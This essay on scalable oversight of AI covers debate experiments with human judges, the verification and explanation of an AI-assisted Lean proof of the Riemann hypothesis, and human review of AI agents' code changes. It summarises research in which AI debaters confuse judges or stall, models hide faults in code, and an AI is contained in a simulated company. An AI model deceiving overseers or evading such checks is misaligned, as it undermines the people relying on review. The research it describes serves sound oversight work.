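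If Alice instead claims 50 papers out of 99, a single bad one would change the result, and Bob might have to check all 50. Under the new rules, Bob can win by showing that the argument is too sensitive to small errors. But an honest Alice who really had only 50 good papers would then have to find a less sensitive argument. The proof also still treats the human judge as an *oracle*, whose answer to the final small question is correct by definition.

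Human judges may get the final question in a debate wrong. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof that is thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. Alice says that the first mistake is on page 1,729, Bob denies it, and they narrow the dispute to whether one statement follows from a few others. The judge may be able to decide this without understanding the terms. Someone who has never heard of a left adjoint can still see that if all left adjoints are unique and this object is a left adjoint, then it is unique. But Irving and colleagues expect readers to feel uneasy about this, because a statement can look logical and still contain a flaw. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, find that even in a very simple model of debate, debaters have reasons to confuse the judge, or to stall when they are losing.

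### Trials with human judges

Researchers usually test whether the opponent makes a difference by comparing debate with *consultancy*, where a single AI system argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time, and the judge can question the system.

In early trials, judges answered questions about a short story they weren't allowed to read, while debaters could show them brief verified quotations. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) found that judges were right 84% of the time with human debaters and 74% with human consultants, but that debate had no advantage when GPT-4 argued. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported more success with AI debaters. Human judges, who read at most 900 words, were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with no help.

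The judges in these trials lacked the text but had the background to understand it. Anyone can follow the right quotation from an ordinary story, so the results reveal little about how people cope with an expertise gap. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that hiding information leaves the judge's reasoning ability intact. It also reports that when researchers hid nothing, a weak AI model did not do significantly better judging a debate than answering the question directly.

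In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested people on subjects most of them knew little about. Their five experiments had 507 participants and covered ten developments in science and technology, including supersonic aircraft, nuclear fusion and 3D-printed organs. Participants weren't allowed to look anything up.

Each person chose between a true statement and a false one, and rated their confidence out of 100. One pair was about American policy in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, which held back an existing market. The false one was that the country had paid for exploratory research and concluded that such flights weren't viable. The person then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each of which made three speeches of at most 100 words,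 and chose again. All six speeches take about two and a half minutes to read at the average speed Brysbaert estimated.

| Procedure | Judges | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy | 80 people | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, then a related question | 89 people | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, majority vote | 72 groups of three | 43.1% | 62.5% |
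| Debate, votes weighted by confidence | 72 groups of three | 45.8% | 65.3% |

In the basic debate experiment, 19 of the 92 judges switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and only 4 switched the other way. With consultancy, where a single adviser argued without an opponent, 16 of 80 switched to the right answer and 18 switched away from it, so accuracy did not improve. Yet the consultants raised the judges' average confidence from 57 to 73, a bigger rise than with debate.

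The gain from debate is unlikely to be luck, but 57.6% accuracy is not much better than tossing a coin. The judges started below 50% because about half of them misunderstood the whole topic, believing, for example, that nobody had ever built a working supersonic aircraft. Debate raised this half's accuracy from 20% to 44%, so most of them still chose the false statement. The difference of nine percentage points between the debate and consultancy groups' final accuracy could easily be chance in groups of this size.

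Combining several people's verdicts gave the best results. For the analysis, Carro and colleagues put people who had read the same debate into groups of three and gave more weight to the more confident people's votes. These groups were right 65.3% of the time, up from 45.8% before the debate. The members didn't have to talk to one another. When other participants discussed a debate in an online chat for up to ten minutes, their accuracy stayed at about 62 or 63%.

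People's confidence also helped show which verdicts to trust. When people were at least 85% confident after a debate, they were right three-quarters of the time, but they were that confident in only 28% of verdicts. A principal with many questions to settle could act on those verdicts and look for other help with the rest.

### Whether the judges learned the subject

In one of the experiments, judges were asked after the debate about something it hadn't covered. A judge who had read about the American ban might have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Judges who had learned from the debate that supersonic airliners existed could work out which was more likely.

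Of the 89 judges, 50.6% were right about the original question beforehand and 58.4% were right about the related one afterwards. These were different questions, so the rise may partly reflect a difference in difficulty. After correction for the number of tests the researchers ran, the result also gave no evidence that the judges did better than guessing (p = 1.0).

Carro and colleagues are more optimistic, because judges did almost equally well on the related question and on the one the systems had debated. But the margin of error on that comparison is around 14 percentage points in either direction, so the study doesn't show that judges learned the subject. Their accuracy was modest even on the debated question, so they had little learning to carry over.

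The human judges would have done far better by copying an AI model's answer. When Carro and colleagues tried AI models as judges, one of them, Gemini 3 Flash, chose the true statement 93% of the time before reading any debate. But copying is safe only if the model is honest, and debate is meant to get good answers when nobody can be sure of that. The questions were also fairly easy for an expert adviser to explain, because each was about a simple fact. Unlike many GPQA questions, they didn't need several steps of reasoning.

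### Judges who already hold a view

The misconceptions in that study were mostly mild, since few people feel strongly about supersonic aircraft. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose COVID-19 because people feel strongly about it. They recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs about the disease and 34 sceptics. Both groups judged whether factual claims were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block bacteria and viruses less well than surgical masks. The AI advisers were copies of GPT-4o that could cite scientific sources, and a session took about 11 minutes.

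| Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream beliefs | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical beliefs | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate made both the mainstream judges and the sceptics more accurate, by about seven percentage points. Consultancy made the mainstream judges less accurate and the sceptics somewhat more accurate. For the sceptics, the difference between debate and consultancy could be due to chance.

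Judges were most at risk of being misled when a consultant argued for the wrong answer. Only 49% of those who started with the right answer kept it. Among mainstream judges the figure was just under 40%, so holding generally accurate beliefs gave them little protection against a misleading argument about a particular claim. Mainstream judges abandoned a right answer less often when an opponent argued the other side, in 9% of debates compared with 23% of consultancies.

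After a debate, the judges were still wrong about three claims in ten. They finished with higher accuracy than Carro and colleagues' participants, perhaps because they had lived through the pandemic and probably knew more about masks and vaccines than those participants knew about fusion.

### Telling a sound summary from a misleading one

At the end of a debate, the judge has two short accounts of a subject, each meant to persuade. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, asks how a layperson can decide which of two rival experts is more credible. Experts often support their conclusions with claims that a layperson can't check, but the layperson can still notice whether each expert answers the other's objections. If one keeps failing to reply, that is some evidence against that expert, though the other may just be the better debater. Liu, Rashkovan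 and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that presentation alone moved 369 judges' verdicts by 8.6 percentage points on average.

Debate is most useful against summaries that mislead by leaving something out. A patient who reads that Lipitor cuts the risk of stroke by "nearly half" may not think to ask a consultant for the absolute reduction, but in a debate the opponent has a reason to volunteer it. The patient then only has to understand the fact, which is much easier than noticing that it was missing. An opponent could also point out harms that a decision aid had left out.

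A debate can supply missing information only if one of the debaters has it. The *Challenger* engineers had no good answer to a misleading objection about a flight at 75°F, because they lacked the temperatures for the undamaged flights. A debate can therefore favour the wrong side when the evidence for the right side isn't ready.

The judge also has to be able to follow the reply. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that many judgments combine several lines of evidence, while a debate follows only one. The strongest argument may also depend on a concept the judge doesn't have, so a misleading summary in familiar terms could beat a sound one that uses that concept. They suggest that judges should reward a debater who successfully argues that the question can't be settled within the debate, because admitting ignorance would do little harm, whereas a successful lie could be disastrous.

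Goldman also considers evidence from outside the argument, such as whether other experts agree and each expert's qualifications, stake in the outcome and track record. Using these clues can take some expertise too, because a novice may not know which qualifications matter.

Some of them are also less informative about AI systems than about people. Ten copies of the same model may agree because they all make the same mistake. Both debaters are trying to win, so neither is disinterested. A track record is more promising, because researchers can stage many debates on questions with known answers and count how often the judges are right. But they can't do this for questions that no one has answered. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites evidence that oversight succeeds less often as the system being overseen grows stronger, so a good record with one generation of AI systems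 may not hold for the next.

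## The Riemann hypothesis proof that its author could not fully explain

Two AI debaters can narrow a dispute to one small point, but a person still has to settle that point and may get it wrong. In mathematics, a computer program can settle it instead. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI model. He published about 17 million lines of code and a four-page note, but no ordinary paper. Within a day, other people had run the code through several checking programs and confirmed that the proof was correct, though nobody, including Alpöge, could yet explain all of it.

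*The Riemann Hypothesis and Prime Numbers* (2026) states the hypothesis that all nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function have real part 1/2. The zeta function extends the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + … to complex numbers, and its zeros are the values of *s* at which it equals 0. The trivial zeros are −2, −4, −6 and so on. The zeros limit how far the number of primes up to *x* can differ from a smooth estimate. There are 78,498 primes up to a million, and the standard formula estimates about 78,628. If the hypothesis is true, the formula's error grows at most slightly faster than √*x*.

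Alpöge chose the approach, which was to adapt an argument about repeated zeros that Sergei Stepanov had used in 1969 to prove a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros counting repeats, so if each zero occurs 50 times, there are at most 20 different ones. Whole numbers have nothing that obviously corresponds to a repeated zero. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge used a chain of mathematical transformations instead, and Claude worked out how long it needed to be. These transformations, called *theta lifts*, turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another. Claude's answer, in a passage of the note reproduced in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, was that a sum over the primes up to *X* needs a chain of √*X* lifts,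 so the primes up to a million need about 1,000.

Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". In a footnote, he conceded that he wasn't yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his account of them, taken from a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense". *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the length of a full version in ordinary language as 60,000 pages. Alpöge had written that it ran to more than 250,000, but he later called this figure a joke, according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*.

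### How Lean checks a proof

Alpöge's code is in Lean, a programming language that Microsoft developed in the early 2010s for verifying software. In Lean, a mathematical statement works like a specification, and a proof is a program that meets it. For example, to prove that the square of every even number is even, one writes a program that takes a number *n* and the number *k* for which *n* = 2*k*, and returns a number whose double is *n*². It can return 2*k*², because 2 × 2*k*² = (2*k*)².

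A small part of Lean, the *kernel*, checks that each step follows from the rules of logic, and rejects the proof if any step doesn't. Only the finished proof has to pass, so an AI system can try thousands of faulty arguments first. The kernel could have bugs, but Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of it in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to occur in another.

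The kernel's acceptance of a file doesn't guarantee that the intended theorem has been proved. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that a file can add assumptions of its own, or leave a gap under a placeholder that Lean provides for unfinished work. Software can find both problems, but a person has to confirm that the statement in the code is the one everybody cares about. If someone defined "nontrivial zero" in a way that no number could satisfy, a one-line program could prove that all nontrivial zeros have real part 1/2, and the kernel would accept it.

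For the Riemann hypothesis, people had done this work before the proof existed. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes adding a formal statement of the hypothesis to Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library. The statement is a few lines long, and nobody could have tailored it to Alpöge's argument. So a sceptic had to read only those lines and the definitions behind them, not the 17 million lines of proof.

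"We have full confidence that Alpöge's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is correct," the Lean and Mathlib communities wrote in a joint statement on 21 November, quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They had used several independent checkers, including two formally proved never to accept an incorrect proof, and ran them on an inert copy so that malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere. Two comparison tools also matched Alpöge's theorem to Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT published a log showing that all 175,187 modules compiled and that the main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms.

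A rival proof shows how much this kind of checking adds. On the day Alpöge announced a proof that was correct but that nobody could read, a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, became public. Masullo had worked on it for almost 12 years without AI. According to a news report reproduced in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, Brian Conrad of Stanford, who had supervised Masullo's doctorate, considered it credible and without major gaps. About ninety people and their coding agents then translated it into Lean. McBurnett (2026) writes in *After the heroes* that they found 293 statements that were false as printed, and showed that the whole argument rests on a step equivalent to the hypothesis itself. Masullo had warned that the draft wasn't ready to submit, so small errors were to be expected. But an expert had missed the central gap,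 even though the draft was written for people to read.

### Why a yes was not enough

Some people need only the verified answer. Many results in number theory, and some in computing, assume a generalised form of the hypothesis, and Alpöge's code also proves a version of that form. A computer scientist who relies on one of these results can now drop the assumption without learning what a theta lift is.

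Most number theorists, by contrast, already believed the hypothesis, so confirmation alone had little value to them. "We really wanted to know why it was true," James Maynard of Oxford told the New York Times, in an interview that Binayak Dasgupta quotes in the Hindustan Times. Maynard had put the chance that the proof was correct at 98 or 99 percent before the communities certified it.

Conrad called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author didn't fully understand. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended Alpöge, though he tells students that understanding is the goal. He wrote that a proof and the understanding of it "are now clearly two quite different things", and that now "the work on RH can begin". He borrowed the mathematician Daniel Litt's image of a library that holds every possible book. In Calegari's account, Alpöge had found the volume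 with the proof and taken it off the shelf, without claiming to have written it in the usual sense.

Conrad's complaint is partly justified, because other mathematicians normally rely on an author to answer questions about a proof. But the certificate removed the main danger of releasing a proof early, that people will waste years on a false argument. If Alpöge had waited until he understood everything, the people who shortened and explained the proof would have started later.

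The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, hasn't decided what to do. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, said the rules date from "a pre-AI era" (International Business Times, *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

Terence Tao of UCLA had argued in a lecture that summer that mathematicians should give less credit for being first to prove something and more for "proof digestion", which includes explaining a result, refereeing it, and eventually giving it "its right proof rather than its first proof". He considers that last step the most valuable. Tao had also expected a proof of the hypothesis to take much longer. In March he said that it would probably require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas, and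 in October he guessed that it would come in 2050. Zador writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that, as far as mathematicians can yet tell, the proof needed no new kind of mathematics. That is encouraging for anyone who wants to understand it, because in Nayebi's model of agreement the hardest thing to share is a set of distinctions that the other party lacks, and number theorists already have most of the concepts in this proof.

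### Badly explained or too long for a lifetime

Litt gives two reasons why people may fail to understand a proof. It may be too long for anyone to take in within a lifetime, or someone may have explained it badly, and better writing can help only in the second case.

OpenAI's explanation of an earlier result was clearly bad. On 6 October, it released a proof of the *quasi-Riemann hypothesis*, which says that there is a fixed boundary below 1 beyond which the zeta function has no zeros. OpenAI's stronger version puts the boundary at 7/8. Infobae's *¿El mayor logro de la IA en matemática?* (2026) compares the zeros to cars on an eight-lane road. OpenAI's model proved that the two outside lanes are empty, while the full hypothesis puts every car on the centre line. Ignoring smaller factors, the 7/8 result limits the error in counting the primes up to 10^80 to about 10^70, and the full hypothesis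 limits it to about 10^40.

Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that he could put the 49-page argument in half a page, which would take less than a minute to read at Brysbaert's average speed. But his earlier techniques had contributed to the result, and he could write for specialists who recognise each technique by name. Other readers would have to learn those techniques first, so they could find the half-page version harder to follow than the full argument.

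Some proofs are short because they prove less. Ji (2026), in *Proof of Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using Q(i)*, set out to write a shorter and more readable version, and shortened it partly by citing a published estimate instead of deriving one. Ji's result is also weaker, with a boundary at 599/600, so the strip it proves free of zeros is 75 times narrower than OpenAI's. The argument still shows that a fixed boundary exists, which may be all a reader wants from it.

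The proof of the full hypothesis also shrank quickly. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, cut the code from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. They also released a more readable version, about four times as long as the shortest. Other people wrote accounts in ordinary mathematical language, and AI drafted much of the text in most of these accounts.

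| Version | Length | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Alpöge and Claude's Lean code | 17.4 million lines | The whole proof |
| Sernau and colleagues' readable code | About 300,000 lines | The whole proof |
| Sernau and colleagues' shortest code | 76,000 lines | The whole proof |
| The rh-lean-roadmap project | 1,687 pages | A detailed reconstruction |
| Bartosz Naskręcki | 1,155 pages | A detailed reconstruction |
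| Michael Rubinstein's exposition | 265 pages | An explanation of the original proof |
| Jimmie Adriazola | 73 pages | A reconstruction that lists the steps it takes on trust |
| Rubinstein's outline | 45 pages | An outline of the shortened proof |
| Olga Holtz | 6 pages | The last part of the argument |

Rubinstein, of the University of Waterloo, explains the basic argument in 15 steps. One central idea is to construct objects that are highly divisible and then show that they are also small. With ordinary whole numbers, for example, a multiple of 2^20 must be 0 or at least 1,048,576 in size, so one that lies between −1,000,000 and 1,000,000 has to be 0.

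Holtz posted the shortest account, the six-page *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (2026), on 2 December. It concerns a weighted sum over certain primes, sampled only at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81 and so on. According to MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026), the hypothesis must be true if the average of this sum stays below a certain limit, because a zero off the line would make the sum swing too high. A reader of Holtz's paper learns why this bound would be enough, but not why it holds, because Holtz does not prove it. That step is the hardest part of the argument and still rests on the Lean proof.

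In srednja.hr's *Velik uspjeh profesora PMF-a*, Siniša Slijepčević of the University of Zagreb says that at least ten summaries appeared within 24 hours, but covered only 15 to 20% of the proof. Most of the difficulty was in the construction of the chain of theta lifts, which took much more work to read. His team put several dozen AI agents on that construction for four days, while mathematicians sent hundreds of prompts to keep the agents on track. By early December, he says, a professional mathematician could read and check the whole proof, but would probably need several years.

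This allows a rough test of Litt's two reasons. Slijepčević says that written versions now run from 500 to 1,000 pages. If "several years" means three years of 2,000 working hours, and the version has 1,000 pages, a mathematician would spend six hours on each page. At that pace, the 60,000 pages Alpöge first had would take 180 years, too long to read in a lifetime. But the proof was that long mostly because it was badly written, and Alpöge wrote that the Lean code "is full of garbage".

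Nobody knows how short a full explanation could be, because failing to find a shorter one doesn't show that none exists. Alpöge expects the argument to be "massively simplified". Slijepčević believes that an elegant proof exists but says mathematicians agree that this isn't it.

### Faster answers and better explanations

The first argument that the gap is growing is the speed at which answers arrive. The quasi-Riemann proof was one of 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released on the same day. thezvi (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, reports that the model used an average of three hours' worth of computing on each solution. A mathematician who spent a week on each manuscript would need almost 14 years. Specialists were still reviewing the quasi-Riemann argument at the end of October, and three weeks later the full hypothesis had been proved. Nine days after that, before anyone had read the whole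 proof, the company Axiom extended Alpöge's method to further families of functions, assuming that three published theorems hold.

The physicist Adam Brown argues the opposite, that an AI that proves more may also explain better. A system that can find a difficult argument may also find an easier route to the same conclusion, and Sernau and colleagues' work with Claude is a good example. Rubinstein had Claude, Codex and Gemini write his 265 pages under his direction. Even AlphaZero, which nobody designed to teach, had some concepts that grandmasters could apparently learn from examples. In *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn*, Dunn (2026) had Claude Fable 5.2 build an interactive introduction for beginners that starts with a sum they could do by hand.

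That introduction mostly helps people understand the question, which is far easier to explain than the proof. Tao calls AI's record on explaining proofs "decidedly mixed", because AI tends to dwell on trivial steps and hurry past the interesting ones. Alpöge's footnote gives similar evidence. Even with help from the model that found the crucial steps, he couldn't vouch for his summary of them.

Proving may keep improving faster than explaining because it is easier to practise. An AI system can submit millions of attempted proofs to Lean and learn immediately which are correct. To find out whether an explanation works, someone has to try to learn from it. Lean also checks only the code, so an explanation in English can contain mistakes even when the theorem is true. The two longest written versions had not had a full independent human review by the end of November. Naskręcki's interactive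 map of the proof partly deals with this by linking the argument to the Lean code line by line, so a reader who doubts a sentence can look up the corresponding step in the code.

In two weeks, this proof went from something nobody could read to something a specialist could finish reading in a few years. That took many of the world's number theorists and a lot of computing, which it got because the problem was so famous. Most of the other 721 manuscripts will get far less attention. So the share of results that people understand can fall even as explanations improve. Oversight has similarly been found to weaken as the system being overseen grows stronger.

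### Decisions without a proof checker

Dasgupta points out that medicine and materials science have nothing comparable to Lean. Lean's kernel needs an exact statement and rules that everyone accepts, and few important decisions come with both. Lean could check that a hospital pump's software never delivers more than a set dose, but not that the dose is right for the patient, because that depends on how the drug behaves in the body and which side effects the patient is willing to risk.

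The Challenger engineers had the same problem. They couldn't derive from axioms how quickly cold rubber springs back, so someone had to measure it, and then someone had to decide how much risk was acceptable. With the Riemann hypothesis, people only had to confirm a few lines that specialists had written in advance, but for a launch or a treatment, writing those lines would be most of the work.

Medicine's closest substitute for formal proof checking is the randomised trial, which can show that a drug works before anyone knows why. But a trial measures the average effect on the kind of people who took part, over the weeks or years it lasted, and it can miss a rare harm. It also takes far longer than the one day Lean's users took to certify Alpöge's proof.

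## Approving the work of many AI agents

Many of the world's number theorists spent two weeks on a single AI-written proof. Developers who supervise AI agents, by contrast, can usually understand each change an agent makes to a program, but agents may propose hundreds of changes a day, and someone has to approve them.

The central difficulty in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* is that a project has to divide its budget among many actions, and the time a reviewer has for each one determines how subtle a problem they can find.

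A comment on the essay gives the example of an agent that fixes a bug, tests the fix and submits it for approval. The reviewer has to judge how good the fix is and whether it does any harm. That requires knowing what the change is for and how the surrounding program works, but not what the best fix would have been.

### Eighteen minutes or 54 seconds per change

A reviewer who works six hours a day can spend 18 minutes on each code change if agents propose 20 a day, but only 54 seconds if they propose 400.

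How long a careful review takes depends largely on the length of the change. Google tells its engineers that 100 lines is usually a reasonable size and 1,000 usually too large, according to *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023). In *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, Kemerer and Paulk (2009) analysed two sets of programs, one of 371 and the other of 246. Individual reviewers who read at most 200 lines an hour, and so spent at least half an hour on every 100 lines, found more than half of the defects in the code.

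AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* describes a study of 2,500 reviews at Cisco that supports a faster pace, up to 500 lines an hour, or 12 minutes for 100 lines. The results come from the company that makes the review software.

| For changes of 100 lines | 20 a day | 400 a day |
|---|---|---|
| Speed one reviewer would need | 333 lines an hour | 6,667 lines an hour |
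| Reviewers needed at 500 lines an hour | 1 | 14 |
| Reviewers needed at 200 lines an hour | 2 | 34 |

The Cisco study concludes that a reviewer going faster than 1,000 lines an hour probably isn't looking at the code at all. Six hours of review a day is also a generous assumption, because the same article recommends stopping after 60 to 90 minutes. The 100 people surveyed in *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (2025) reported a median of about three hours of review a week.

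Reading faster may not help much. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) cites a 1991 study in which inspectors found errors in 3.7% of lines at 150 lines an hour, 1.5% at 450 and 0.8% at 750. That works out at about six errors an hour at every speed. The inspectors may have gone faster because the code had fewer errors, but Kemerer and Paulk also found that speed mattered after allowing for differences in the developers' ability.

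Low throughput (the number of changes reviewed) soon leads to high latency (the wait for each verdict). If 400 changes arrive each day and the reviewer spends 18 minutes on each, 20 are reviewed and 380 are left over. After five days, 1,900 changes are waiting, and the newest will wait 95 working days. Extra reviewers would clear the queue, but if each review took half an hour, an agent that needs approval for ten steps in a row would wait five hours even with a reviewer always free.

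### Whether people read what they approve

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers each submitted 51% more code changes than a year earlier, with AI agents responsible for most of the increase. The changes were also about twice as long, so each developer produced roughly three times as much code. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell. At Anthropic, output per engineer also tripled in a year, and Anthropic acknowledges in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* that reviewers skim many changes.

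*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 people who use coding agents. Of these, 69% agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with the agents, and 50% said they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

Agents also ask permission for actions such as running commands or opening confidential files, which can cause damage that never shows up in the code. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Knowing the risks didn't seem to help, since 70% of those aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved actions this way, compared with 43% of the others. These figures are self-reported, and a quick approval can be reasonable when the action is familiar and harmless.

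In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews of agents' changes by 400 people over seven months on GitHub, a website where developers share code. From the first half of each person's reviews to the second, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the median wait for a review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5. Comments on particular lines of code fell by 22% between people's first reviews and their last. Approval of human-written changes fell over the same period, so reviewers hadn't simply become more lenient in general.

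Yu and colleagues think reviewers most likely got into the habit of approving as their workload grew. But the researchers had no measure of code quality. If the agents were improving, a careful reviewer would also have approved more changes and found less to comment on.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 agent-written changes and found no recorded review for 61% of them. AI tools alone reviewed most of the rest, and people took part in reviewing only 16% of the total. Some people may have read a change without leaving a comment.

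People also neglect to review human-written code, however. In projects that had both kinds of change, people took part in reviewing 30% of the agents' changes and 31% of the human-written ones. Their comments differed more, with about 26% of those on agents' changes being instructions to an AI tool, compared with 2% of those on human-written changes.

Some evidence suggests that people take more care with AI-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review when AI had written the code. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that agents' changes were reviewed less often than human-written ones, but the share reviewed was rising. The median time before a project accepted an agent's change also rose, from about 20 minutes in May 2025 to two or three hours by early 2026,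 although much of that time may have been spent waiting.

*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed files of about 77 lines. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as AI-generated. Participants looked at the labelled passages for longer, though their eye movements showed no sign of more thorough reading. They had up to ten minutes per file, 11 times as long as the reviewer with 400 changes has for each change, so the experiment shows little about how people review under that kind of time pressure.

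### How supervising agents may wear people down

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people get worse at reviewing agents' work as they do more of it. If so, they will catch fewer mistakes than the time they have for review would suggest. Someone who uses an agent has to pursue their own goal, follow the agent's plan and judge each request for permission at the same time. After many routine requests, they stop paying close attention. They also get less practice at the work itself, so they are less able to notice when the agent gets it wrong. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an "irony of automation", because the people who have to step in when a machine fails get less practice as the machine improves.

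The paper draws on earlier research and has no new data. Its prediction fits the results of Yu and colleagues, but those results could also mean that the agents improved. The paper proposes a test that could help to tell these explanations apart, in which employers plant known errors in agents' work and count how many the reviewers catch. If reviewers caught fewer as they gained experience, better agents couldn't explain the drop.

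Mitchell and colleagues reject the argument that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine only returns results, while an agent acts on the user's behalf. They also recommend that reviewers write down their own view before seeing the agent's, take breaks, switch between tasks and regularly do the work without AI. These remedies are sensible, but nearly all take up reviewers' time. In the example with 400 changes, spending an hour a day working without AI would cut the time for reviewing each change from 54 seconds to 45.

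### When the agent is more capable than its overseer

More time may also help less when the agent is far more capable than the person checking it. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how the success of oversight depends on this difference in capability. They had AI models play four games in which one side oversees and the other tries to defeat the oversight.

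They used Elo ratings, the scale best known from chess. Only the difference between two ratings matters:

chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400))

The gap is the opponent's rating minus the overseer's. The overseer wins half the time when the ratings are equal, about 24% of the time when the gap is 200 points, and about 9% when it is 400. Stockfish's rating is about 800 points higher than Magnus Carlsen's.

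Each model had a rating for general ability, based on people's preferences between chatbots' answers, and separate ratings for its skill in each game. The formula applies to skill within a game, so Engels and colleagues fitted lines relating the two kinds of rating. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed if the overseen model were 400 points ahead in general ability. They allowed for oversight in stages, with each trusted model helping check a slightly stronger one.

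| Game | Overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two AI debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify the player secretly working against the group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a fault that another model has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep an AI system contained in a simulated company | 9.4% |

Debate had by far the highest success rate, but a judge guessing at random would be right half the time, while random play almost never wins the other games. Success rates generally fell further as the capability gap between overseers and their opponents widened. In the code game, greater general capability helped overseers only a little but helped their opponents a lot.

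The overseers were AI models, so these figures apply to people only by analogy. A person might do better in the code game, since Engels and colleagues say the hidden faults were often obvious to humans. The overseers also faced opponents that were trying to win, whereas a reviewer at work may mostly be looking for honest mistakes.

The gap in ability and the number of actions can multiply each other's effect on review time. If agents propose twice as many changes and each takes twice as long to understand, reviewing them all takes four times as many hours.

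### Reading a sample

A reviewer who spends half an hour on each change can read 12 a day, or 3% of the 400. If 20 of the 400 contain the same kind of mistake, a random sample of 12 has a 46% chance of including at least one. After five days and 60 changes, the chance is above 95%. Sampling is a good way to find a common fault, if the reviewer can recognise it. But if only one change is dangerous, the reviewer has a 3% chance of reading it.

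Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish between real-time oversight, which corrects single outputs before they do harm, and systemic oversight, which looks for patterns over many cases and leads to changes in the system. Sampling is useful mainly for systemic oversight, because it shows the reviewer how the agents usually behave but not whether any particular one of the 388 changes not in the sample is sound.

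Giving agents more freedom is easier to accept if someone can undo their mistakes later. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them do so, 34 of the 175 answers mentioned ways to limit or reverse damage. Agents also don't have to wait for approval if their work is easy to undo, which removes most of the delay. This works for a faulty line of code, but not for a payment or a leaked password.

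### Ranking by stakes

Reviewers can spend their time on the code changes most likely to do harm. Meta's RADAR system first applies fixed rules, such as excluding certain sensitive code. A statistical model then estimates how risky the change is, and an AI reviewer reads it. AI-written changes that fail these checks go to a person, but some that pass are put into use without anyone reading them. RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and put more than 331,000 of them into use.

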